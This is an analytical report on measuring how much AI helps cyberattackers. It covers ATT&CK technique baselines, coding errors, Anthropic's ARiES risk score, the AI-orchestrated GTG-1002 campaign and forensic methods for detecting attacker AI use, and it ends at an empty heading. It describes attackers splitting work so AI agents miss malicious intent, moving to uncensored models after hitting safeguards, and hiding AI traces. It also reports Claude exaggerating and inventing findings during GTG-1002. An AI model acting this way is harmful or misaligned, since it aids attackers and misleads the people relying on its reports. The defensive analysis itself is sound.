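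How common a technique appears also depends on what investigators look for. Over five years, at least one of Red Canary's ten most common techniques appeared in 46% of its detections. The company says that when an unexpected technique enters its top ranks, it is almost always because its own analysts have started watching a new area. It has seen more abuse of cloud services and online identities as it has invested in monitoring them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which analysed more than a million security events from several companies, also warns that shifts over time may reflect "the community's ability to detect certain techniques" more than changes in what attackers do. A jump in some technique after 2023 might therefore come from better detectors, which AI is also improving.

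What gets published also affects how rare a technique appears. Cyentia found that 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of its 22 sources. Yet Rahman and colleagues, who worked from individual attack reports, found mentions of 76% of all techniques and sub-techniques together. The gap probably exists because annual summaries list the most common techniques and omit the rare ones, which a rarity baseline needs. Reports on single attacks have the opposite bias, since a security company is more likely to publish an unusual case than another stolen password. Rahman and colleagues also used only reports that MITRE cites as examples of techniques, and MITRE needs examples of rare techniques as much as common ones. A baseline built from such reports probably contains too many rare techniques.

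The victims in those reports are unusual as well. In a random sample of 161 reports, government was the most common target, with 32, followed by energy with 11 and defence with 10. The attackers were organised groups, many of them spies. By contrast, Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers in Verizon's data as high or critical risk. If experienced spies use rare techniques more than the average banned account does, the baseline from the old reports is too high for this comparison, and any effect of AI on less skilled attackers would be harder to see.

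The direction of a trend can depend on what is counted. According to Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026), the security company Picus analysed 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and found a 38% decline in the technique of encrypting a victim's data, the hallmark of ransomware. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, up from 44% the year before. Both findings can be right, because a single attack may involve many files that steal passwords or open back doors and only one that encrypts, and some gangs now steal data and demand money without encrypting anything. A researcher who used Picus's data as the baseline for Anthropic's accounts would be comparing malicious files with people.

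### Errors in the coding

Analysts can't read every report about every attack, so many datasets rely on software to pick out the techniques. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tested 29 such methods on 90 reports about the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils campaigns, each named after the software involved. A method's recall is the share of the reports' techniques that it finds, and its precision is the share of its answers that are correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one.

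The best F1 was 78.6% for SolarWinds and 54.9% for XZ Utils. With all the reports on a campaign pooled, the eight methods that used a language model had a median recall of 56.5%, so a typical one missed more than four techniques in ten. Even the best recall with pooled reports was only 75% for SolarWinds and 87% for Log4j. Most attacks only ever get a single report, and on single reports the median recall was 44%. The language model in these tests was small and dates from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

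Software that labels techniques probably misses rare ones more often than common ones, which distorts a comparison more than missing both equally would. All fifteen of the tested text classifiers that learn from labelled examples wrongly reported phishing, the exploitation of public-facing software and the use of command interpreters, which are among the most common techniques in any dataset. Such classifiers have few examples of rare techniques to learn from. In the collection that supplied the test reports, 55 of 82 techniques appeared five times or fewer. Suppose software finds rare techniques half as often as common ones. A true rare share of 2.5% would then show up as 1.3%. If careful human coders labelled the AI users and software labelled the baseline, AI users would appear to try rare techniques almost twice as often, even if the two groups were identical.

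Human coders make mistakes too. Das and colleagues had two researchers independently check the ATT&CK labels in 25 of their hand-coded reports. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, a level conventionally called substantial. After the two discussed their differences, 34 of the 147 labels (23.1%) were changed or dropped. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because more than one label can fit the same behaviour.

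Small shares are especially sensitive to labeling errors, because almost all the observations are of common techniques, and mislabeling even a small fraction of them can produce more false rare observations than there are real ones. If the true rare share were 0.5% and coders mistakenly labeled 2% of the common techniques as rare, the measured share would be about 2.5%, and four-fifths of the "rare" observations would be errors. Comparing two groups is more reliable than using either figure alone, provided that the same coders apply the same rules and the same edition of ATT&CK to both. Errors that affect both groups equally are then unlikely to change which group has the higher share, although they still distort the size of the gap.

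### How much 9,897 observations can show

The 9,897 observations in Verizon's plot are not independent. They come from only 793 attackers, an average of about 12.5 each, and one attacker's choices resemble each other. Somebody who asks about one obscure technique is more likely to ask about another. The 95% margin of error around 2.5% is therefore probably wider than the 0.31 percentage points or so it would be if the observations were independent.

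Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if observations from the same attacker are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all the same. With m observations per attacker,

effective sample size = number of observations ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Nobody has published ρ for these data. If it is 0.1, the divisor is about 2.15, and the 9,897 observations give as much information as 4,600 independent ones. The margin then grows to about 0.45 points, which plausibly puts the true share between 2.05% and 2.95%. If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample is about 2,200 and the margin is 0.65 points. The real margin is somewhat wider than either, because the attackers contributed unequal numbers of observations, and a few with 40 or 50 techniques strongly affect the estimate.

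Recording more requests from the same attackers would help little. With ρ at 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 793 ÷ 0.1, or 7,930, however many requests each attacker makes, and only adding more attackers would raise that limit.

The baseline needs the same correction. The 10,370 mentions from before 2023 come from 667 reports, and with ρ at 0.1 they count as about 4,200 independent observations. With samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 points, so an analyst could easily tell a rare share of 2.5% from a baseline of 1%, but not from a baseline of 2%. The rough estimate for ordinary attackers, between 1% and 2%, includes both baselines.

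## Does counting techniques show which attackers AI helps most?

Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't gives at best an average, which can hide a few attackers whom AI helps far more than the rest. Security teams have traditionally judged how dangerous attackers are partly by how many techniques they were seen using, since only skilled and well-funded groups could use many. In the June 2026 analysis of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues checked whether this still works by comparing each account's techniques with a risk score that Anthropic devised.

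### A risk score out of 100

Anthropic calls its measure the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent to do harm, technical skill, intelligence linking the account to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm requested, and how much the interface allows the attacker to automate |
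| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation |

Claude grades the attacker's technical skill from the prompts and tools used. The impact points come from Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful use, and from its investigators' judgement. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case still stands out when one is missing or unclear. Suppose an attacker with plainly malicious aims has built working malware with Claude, but Anthropic has found no victim. The account scores 28 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 58. Multiplying would give zero, and Anthropic would overlook someone it wants to catch before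 the malware is released. In their other example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would again give zero, because the beginner intends no harm.

Adding the parts is a poor way to measure uplift, though it makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to examine first. A skilled spy who got nothing useful from Claude could still get up to 35 points for threat alone. And if Claude writes the same malware for an expert who could have written it alone in two days and a novice who never could have, it helps the novice more, but the expert gets more points for skill.

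Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful" and measure how concerning a case is. Yet they treat the scores as an indicator of uplift when they conclude that skill, interface and number of techniques predict uplift poorly. ARiES contains no estimate of what the attacker would have achieved without AI, so an account with a high score may have gained a great deal from Claude or very little.

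### Which accounts scored highest

The number of techniques was only weakly related to the score. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared).

Skill made little difference to the number of techniques either. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago, 16 techniques, the median for all accounts, might have pointed to a mature and well-funded operation. Attack reports from before 2023 partly support them, with a median of 13 techniques in attacks carried out mostly by organised groups. However, an account that asked Claude about 16 techniques may not have used all of them.

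The kind of technique mattered more than the number. Two-thirds of the accounts sought help with writing malware, and common techniques such as targeted phishing were about as frequent among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest. The highest-risk accounts differed in using AI for hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others in the network, averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that was nearly as strong a marker of high risk. Several others were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole set, including stealing stored passwords from a computer's operating system and planting web shells, which are hidden pages on a victim's web server that let an intruder send it commands.

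Some of these comparisons rest on very few accounts. Fewer than 12 of the 832 used AI with remote services such as SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine, yet this technique is among those said to be three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts. When Verizon received its data, fewer than 1% of 793 accounts, or at most seven, were in the high and critical tiers. If "highest-risk" means those two tiers, a threefold difference could rest on two or three accounts. Most of the 54 accounts that used lateral movement were probably medium risk or lower, so the technique is a better sign of a raised score than of a place in the top tiers.

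Lateral movement may not even predict the score better than a plain count of techniques does. A ten-point gap sounds much stronger than a correlation of 0.27, but the two figures are on different scales. A gap between two groups converts to a correlation as follows, where p is the share of accounts in the smaller group and the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average:

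correlation = (gap ÷ standard deviation) × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is 0.065, so the square root is about 0.25. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a gap of about ten points gives a correlation of roughly 0.25, slightly below the figure for the number of techniques. A larger standard deviation would lower the correlation further. Lateral movement picks out a small group with a high average, but it is little help in telling the other 778 accounts apart.

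Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk profile between accounts restricted to chat, to Anthropic's programming interface or to coding tools. This is odd, because the vulnerability part gives the most points to Claude Code and the programming interface. Either the interface carries few points, or the roughly 170 accounts that did not use Claude Code, one in five, were too few to reveal a difference.

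### How much of the pattern is built in

The link between hands-on techniques and high scores may come partly from the way Anthropic scores accounts. An account where Claude spreads through a victim's network is likely to receive more points for the model's contribution and for impact than one where Claude tidied up a script. Lateral movement would then be associated with high scores even if the attackers who used it gained no more from AI than the others. Guru and colleagues also write that lateral movement, password theft and web shells carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that ARiES awards extra points for those techniques, their link with high scores is mostly a result of the scoring rule.

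Claude grades technical skill, which is part of the score, so they checked skill for this kind of circularity. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. They then ranked all 832 accounts with and without the skill points. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, which measures how similar the order of two lists is, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order.

The check shows that Claude's opinion of an attacker's skill does not drive the ranking. It doesn't test the model's contribution or the impact, the parts of the score most likely to be higher for hands-on use. Testing those would require a measure from outside the score, such as each attacker's number of victims, which Anthropic often cannot see.

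### Why more accounts reached medium risk

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

Because so few accounts are in the top two tiers, nearly all of the change must have been from low to medium. The boundary between those tiers also seems to fall in the middle of the distribution, where a modest change in scores moves many accounts across it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rose by about 0.58 standard deviations, which is about six points out of 100 if the standard deviation is 10.

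The techniques hardly changed. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Account Discovery rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Anthropic concludes that attackers are using AI deeper in their attacks. The direction of these changes fits that conclusion, but Guru and colleagues themselves call the shift "subtle", and it looks small beside a 22.6-point jump in the share of riskier accounts.

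Lateral movement alone can't explain the jump. If each half of the year had 416 accounts, an increase of 22.6 percentage points would be about 94 accounts, but only 54 used AI for lateral movement in the whole year. Password theft and the use of web shells may account for some of the rest. Anthropic's release of stronger models during the year may also have contributed. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025.

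Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. It could even produce the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and that Anthropic catches 20% of each group in the first half. Its records then contain 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk accounts, so 33% are medium risk. If Anthropic improves its safeguards and catches 50% of the medium-risk attackers in the second half, but still 20% of the low-risk attackers, its records contain 200 low-risk and 250 medium-risk accounts. The medium-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

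Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for cyberattacks in response to the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which it discovered in mid-September 2025, near the start of the second half. The classifiers help find accounts and also supply some of the impact points, so changing them could have affected both which attackers entered the data and how they scored. Guru and colleagues point out that more attackers, including some with little skill, asked for help with work inside networks. This favours a real change, but better classifiers would probably also catch more of those people. If Anthropic has kept the records, it could run its newer classifiers on activity from the first half to see how many more medium-risk accounts they find.

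### The campaign that scored 100

GTG-1002 got the maximum score, and it's the main reason Anthropic thinks that lists of techniques miss an important kind of uplift. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

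A human operator entered a target into a software framework the group had built, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs for several instances of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude surveyed the target, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it collected. The framework tracked progress and used the results of each step to set the next, so work could resume after several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had been done.

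People made the most important decisions, approving the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes.

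Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type them. The estimate therefore reflects how much of the activity Claude carried out more than how much of the skill it supplied. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

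The campaign used 30 techniques, but that number can't explain its score, since dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk ones used more. Its tools were mostly ordinary open-source security-testing programs. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to orchestration, meaning that an AI agent chained the stages together, carried them out and chose what to do next with little human direction.

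The score of 100 is weak support for this, because Anthropic published ARiES seven months after it disclosed the campaign, and the score is based partly on the judgement of Anthropic's investigators. The maximum score also does not imply a high rate of success, since most of the roughly 30 attacks failed. But the argument about counting does not depend on the score. A list of 30 techniques does not show that one operator was working on many targets at once, or that software was choosing the next step.

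MITRE has since listed the campaign's techniques too, using Anthropic's public report. Its list, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, has 26 entries, while Anthropic counted 30. MITRE's list does not include three techniques that Guru and colleagues name as signs of how hands-on the campaign was: logging in to other machines by SSH, exploiting remote services and compressing the stolen data.

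MITRE's list also has no lateral movement techniques, although Anthropic's public report describes Claude using stolen passwords to spread through victims' systems. MITRE coded this as Valid Accounts (T1078), which ATT&CK places under other tactics. An analyst who relied on MITRE's list would therefore miss lateral movement, Anthropic's strongest marker of high risk, in the account with the highest score.

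MITRE's record shows Claude's role mostly in the comments. Of the 26 entries, 23 have a comment that mentions Claude Code, such as one about collecting large volumes of data without human direction. Only one entry, for obtaining access to Claude Code, is specifically about AI. An analyst who counts the identification numbers and ignores the comments would miss almost everything that made the campaign unusual.

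### Doubts about the campaign, and Anthropic's reply

Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account when it appeared in November 2025. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses or file fingerprints that let others check their own networks. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detection for them already exists. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an offensive security specialist who objected that Anthropic gave no ATT&CK codes and little that anyone could verify. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst, told Information Age he accepted that AI would let attackers work at greater scale, but he wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets.

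Others questioned Anthropic's account itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what other users can't. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state-sponsored group with access to private Chinese models would choose an American service that was likely to notice. She suggested that the group may have wanted publicity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published open models, so LeCun had a stake in that argument, as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

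Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied to some of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories that had information-sharing agreements. He also said that people had built the framework, which he described as the hardest part of the operation, and that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". As evidence of the group's origin, he cited its choice of targets and the overlap of its infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese operations. The operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

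Even with this reply, outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of the facts. However, Check Point Research (2026), the research arm of a security company, notes that a later breach of Mexican government agencies had a similar architecture and left forensic records that investigators recovered. This supports the claim that such operations are possible but doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002.

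Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, raised the objection most relevant to uplift, which was that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Klein's closest answer was an estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. That roughly fits Anthropic's figure that human operators did 10% to 20% of the work, since a person doing that share can do the job of five to ten people.

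That is a rare attempt to estimate what would have happened without AI, but it concerns labour, and it leaves out the effort of building the framework. The number of extra organisations the group entered because of AI depends on whether it would otherwise have assigned ten people to the job. A state intelligence service might well have done so, in which case AI saved it money and staff but led to few extra victims. A lone criminal who could not hire anyone would have gained much more from the same software.

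### Giving orchestration an entry in ATT&CK

Anthropic wants ATT&CK to record orchestration. In June, Guru and colleagues listed three behaviours that had no identification number: using an AI agent to run a whole attack, having it decide in real time where to go next, and letting it act without human intervention. They proposed new categories that cut across the existing ones and said Anthropic was discussing the question with MITRE. MITRE added AI techniques in October, too late for Anthropic's data, so someone would have to code the accounts again to find out how common those techniques were.

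An entry for orchestration would give investigators a common name for the behaviour and let them count the attacks that use it. It would barely change a simple count of techniques, since GTG-1002's total would rise only from 30 to 31. A yes-or-no entry would also group an agent that chained two steps with one that ran an operation against 30 targets. Analysts would learn more if they also recorded the time between steps, the number of targets under attack at once and the points at which a person intervened.

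Orchestration may also soon stop separating the most dangerous attackers from the rest. In June, Anthropic called the software attackers build around a model a more durable sign of high risk than any technique. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that publicly available software reproduced much of it. The report covers the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so it doesn't show how common the method is among ordinary misusers.

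The new entries would also need a definition that separates an agent's decisions from older automation. Criminals have long used scripts that scan for a weakness, exploit it and install malware without anyone at the keyboard. The difference is visible in Anthropic's records, which contain the model's reasoning and commands, but a victim's logs may contain only the resulting logins and file transfers. A script, an AI agent or a fast human team could all have produced those.

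## How can investigators tell that an attacker used AI?

Investigators sometimes find direct evidence that an attacker used AI, such as the attacker's conversation with a model, a prompt inside the malware, or an AI agent caught on a decoy server. More often they have only the style of some code or the pace of an intrusion to judge by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, warns that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", because something other than AI could explain the same trends. Mistakes in these judgements carry over into any comparison of attackers with and without AI, and ordinary error rates can make a real difference look half its size.

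### The attacker's own conversation

An AI company's logs are the best proof that somebody used its model, but they are weaker proof that the user was an attacker. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and these testers ask for much the same help as criminals. Guru and colleagues describe a Cyber Verification Program through which Anthropic lets defenders keep using its models for such work. If Anthropic mistakenly banned a genuine tester, it would count that person as an attacker in its data.

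Anthropic has also begun to block some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests for ransomware. A blocked request shows that someone wanted help with a technique, but not that they got it, so technique counts from these models will overstate AI's help unless analysts separate blocked requests from answered ones.

Attackers' own machines hold similar evidence, because coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what a team at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, learned by collecting these logs. The attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The team found three main uses of AI: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns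 on a larger scale, and searching for vulnerabilities. Some of the people searching for vulnerabilities wanted the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, so here too it is hard to separate attackers from researchers.

These logs can show what an attacker did after leaving a provider's service. One attacker whom the Talos team followed gave up on a model with safeguards and moved to an uncensored one, which completed the task. The first provider's records would end when the attacker left, and an analyst who had only those records might conclude that the safeguards had worked.

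Recovered files can also connect an attacker's prompts to the results. A French-speaking attacker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate developer, used an AI tool to turn public information about a critical flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords. The attacker scanned 9,180 computers and took credentials and source code from 54 of them, or 0.6%. AI companies seldom learn how many systems an attacker stole from. But even this unusually complete record doesn't show how many the developer would have stolen from without AI.

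Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers could do with AI. Novices built working tools that did little and struggled to go further, while experts built complex software with the same kinds of assistant. Guru and colleagues found that skill was a poor predictor of the risk score they used, but Talos judged something different, the quality of what attackers produced with AI. Experts would have built better tools than novices even without AI, so their better results don't show that AI helped them more.

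Timestamps in a recovered log let analysts measure an attacker's speed, which a list of techniques omits. Trend Micro studied the session logs of an attacker who ran a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, by giving an AI instructions in Russian. At 12:42 the attacker told the AI to study how to move the botnet's control server, and by 12:48 the new servers were running. At 14:20, after a break, the attacker learned that none of the hijacked computers had connected. The AI identified the problem at 15:12, and the attacker had fixed it by 15:22. Trend Micro says the debugging took only ten minutes, but by the same timestamps, no hijacked computers were connected to the new servers for at least an hour.

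Logs of this kind come only from attackers who made mistakes. Careful attackers are probably more skilled on average, so even with a very large collection of logs, investigators could underestimate what experts do with AI.

### Prompts in malware and traps for agents

Investigators can sometimes find evidence of AI use in the malware itself. LameHug, which the Russian state-backed group Fancy Bear used against Ukraine, prompts a language model while it runs to help it survey a computer and gather documents. An analyst with a copy of the program can read the prompts, which leaves little doubt that the attackers built AI into the operation. But CrowdStrike's researchers saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026).

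Malware can also use AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer. Red Canary reports attempts to do this in attacks that spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The AI company would presumably record the malware's requests under the victim's account, so they would appear to come from the victim.

If attackers use AI only to write the malware, the finished program makes no calls to a model and contains no prompts, so investigators need luck to find evidence of AI use. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the source code of TuxBot, a program for building botnets. The code still contained safety comments and reasoning from the model that had helped write it, according to FastNetMon's *New IoT Botnet Reveals How LLMs Are Changing Malware Development* (2026). Such text is much better evidence of AI use than coding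 style, because a human programmer has no reason to write it. But compiling the source code normally removes the comments, and most victims have only the finished program.

Unit 42 found TuxBot only about 70% functional, with flaws that suggest the developers had barely reviewed the generated code. The lack of review probably also explains the leftover comments, since a developer careful enough to repair the code would have deleted them. Malware that investigators trace to AI through such comments will therefore tend to be poor, making AI-written malware as a whole look worse than it is.

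Investigators can also set traps for AI agents during an attack. An agent consists of a model, which chooses the actions, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoys that identify both. The researchers compare the text an agent produces with samples from known models, looking for patterns they call the model's accent. They narrow down the harness by testing how it behaves, for example whether it cuts off a command or runs several tools at once.

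Earlier decoys contained instructions for the agent, so they could fail if the model ignored those instructions. The new traps work while the agent pursues its own goal. They still require an attacker to enter the decoy, and investigators need samples from the model the attacker used. An attacker's privately modified model might match none of the samples, or match those from a different model. Recognising a harness also doesn't show that its user is a criminal, since security testers can run the same software.

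### Style and speed

Without such traces, investigators fall back on writing style. Software that detects AI-written text does well in controlled tests but wrongly flags some human writing, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a paper on how experts establish who wrote a text. Methods for identifying an author also do worse on short texts and on texts that people and models wrote together. Phishing emails are usually short, and an attacker may well have edited the model's draft. The paper recommends that analysts report a degree of AI involvement, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of a yes or no. A count of AI attacks needs a yes or no for every case, so it leaves out both the degree and the uncertainty.

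Speed is even weaker evidence. Cisco Talos found an automated system that had broken into 766 computers within 24 hours, or about one every two minutes. Ordinary scripts could work that fast, so investigators can't tell from that pace whether a model made any of the decisions. Speed is stronger evidence when each step depends on understanding the result of the previous one, as when an intruder opens an unfamiliar database and writes a correct query within seconds. But attackers can hide this speed by adding pauses.

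### VoidLink, judged four times

VoidLink is malware that hides in Linux computers, particularly the cloud servers on which companies run their software. Within about two months of its discovery, investigators had assessed AI's role in it from the compiled program, the developer's planning files, the attacks and the source code. The case is therefore a rare chance to compare how well these different kinds of evidence work.

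Check Point Research published the first analysis of the malware in January 2026 and thought Chinese-affiliated developers had built and maintained it. Its maturity suggested a large effort by an advanced group.

Three days later, the security company Sysdig published *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), based on the compiled programs. Its researchers put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, citing identically formatted debug messages, the placeholder name "John Doe" and templates that filled in every possible field. They also saw signs of human expertise, such as precise technical comments in Chinese and deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They concluded that a skilled developer had probably designed the malware and used AI for the routine parts.

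On 20 January, Check Point published far stronger evidence, which it obtained because the developer had mistakenly left a directory open on a server. The directory held VoidLink's source code, planning documents, and files that TRAE, a programming environment with an AI agent, creates automatically to preserve the user's instructions. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a detailed schedule for three teams of programmers, covering 20 weeks in one document and 30 in others. The earliest document is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December, a week later, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

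Check Point's researchers saw the malware grow much faster than scheduled and concluded that one person had probably directed an AI model that wrote both the plan and the code. The model apparently invented the three teams, which had looked like evidence of a well-funded organisation. Check Point says the first working version took less than a week, though the two dates are seven days apart.

The researchers then gave the recovered specifications to a model in TRAE and asked it to build the program one stage at a time, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This shows that the method works, but it is limited evidence that AI wrote VoidLink, because the specifications were so detailed that a human programmer following them would also have produced similar code. The files that TRAE created are stronger evidence because they record the use of AI directly.

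The one-week figure became less certain in February, when Cisco Talos reported victims of VoidLink going back to September 2025, two months before the earliest planning document. Talos thought these attacks involved version 1.0 and that the leaked documents described version 2.0. Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no evidence of the malware in use in September and could not verify activity outside its own data. But its own findings are compatible with Talos's explanation, because the leaked instructions suggest that the developer gave the AI a small existing codebase, which the model then rewrote completely. The week may therefore be the time the rewrite took.

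A model wrote the 30-week plan for VoidLink, so the plan doesn't measure how long people would have taken. Comparing it with the one-week result therefore doesn't show that AI made the developer thirty times faster. Talos judged that a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI tools, but this is an expert's guess and is weak evidence of what this particular developer could have done without them.

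The security company Elastic later obtained source code for the part of VoidLink that hides it from administrators. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes at least four generations of this component and a folder with ten successive attempts to solve one problem. Elastic's researchers thought comments such as "Approach 2" looked like a model's reasoning left in the code. They also found signs that a person had tested the software on real systems.

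Sysdig's researchers took the Chinese comments as evidence of a human expert, while Elastic's thought many of them read like a tutorial, explaining things an experienced kernel programmer would never bother to explain. Elastic already knew about Check Point's leak and Sysdig did not, so Elastic's reading is not an independent test of style as evidence. Rhys Downing, a researcher at the security company Ontinue who also wrote after the leak, took the labels and debug messages as signs of minimal human review, but still judged the malware technically capable in *VoidLink*.

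Sysdig correctly inferred from style that the developer had used AI, but style was a poor guide to how much the AI had done, and estimating uplift depends on knowing that. If the developer already knew the Linux kernel well, AI mainly saved time; otherwise, it may have made the project possible.

Even once it is settled that AI wrote VoidLink, it is unclear whether attacks using it belong in a count of AI attacks. Talos found that the people deploying it did not seem to use AI tools during their break-ins, so these intrusions would belong in a count of attacks with AI-built malware but not in a count of attacks that AI carried out. Talos also could not rule out that the people deploying it were conducting an authorised security exercise, since the software included audit records and separate access levels for supervisors.

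Check Point said that seeing the developer's files gave it "a visibility we almost never get" and wondered how many other sophisticated programs AI had built without leaving such traces.

### Attackers who leave no record

An attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no log with any provider. Stolen or resold access appears in a provider's logs, but under somebody else's name. Axios reported that Talos found some attackers who appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts. Sophos (2026) documented criminals selling brokered access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. If several buyers shared one key, their requests would look like the work of a single versatile attacker, and the number of techniques per account would rise even though no individual attacker was using more techniques.

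Attackers can also divide the work between providers. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a workspace that held records from Claude, the Chinese model Qwen and SecFlow, a system that passed short tasks to AI workers. Anthropic could have seen only the work done with Claude. The workspace also showed that AI organised the work, while the break-ins relied on conventional scripts, public code and leaked passwords. A list of techniques compiled from the victims' evidence would therefore have looked ordinary.

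Some attackers erase their traces. VoidLink's operators can order it to wipe system logs, delete the command history and remove itself, according to Sysdig, and it has a setting that limits its activity to business hours. Investigators who arrive after a clean-up can no longer tell when the intruder took each step, and that timing may have been their only evidence of an AI agent. Removing signs of AI from malware is even easier, since a developer can delete telltale comments and debug messages in minutes.

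Investigators may not keep their current visibility into attackers' use of AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reviews the main sources of evidence and predicts that several will deteriorate, especially for skilled attackers. Attackers are likely to leave commercial services if open models become roughly as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. There are already signs of this. The attacker who moved to an uncensored model switched after running into safeguards, and Britain's cybersecurity agency links much of this autumn's activity to cheap open models and resold access. Safeguards may still be worthwhile, but any attacker they drive away could continue using AI where nobody keeps a log.

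Other changes would help investigators. More attacks with AI will mean more mistakes and more recovered logs, and attackers may stay with commercial models as long as those are clearly better at some tasks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that decoy servers could be a lasting source of evidence. Decoys don't depend on AI companies cooperating or attackers being careless, although researchers would have to keep collecting samples from new models. Recovering logs from incidents is less dependable because many victims never report an attack. The paper cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

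Provider data would be particularly misleading if skilled attackers left commercial AI services first. The attackers remaining in the data would be less skilled each year, and analysts could mistake this change for a decline in AI's usefulness to attackers.

### What wrong labels do to a comparison

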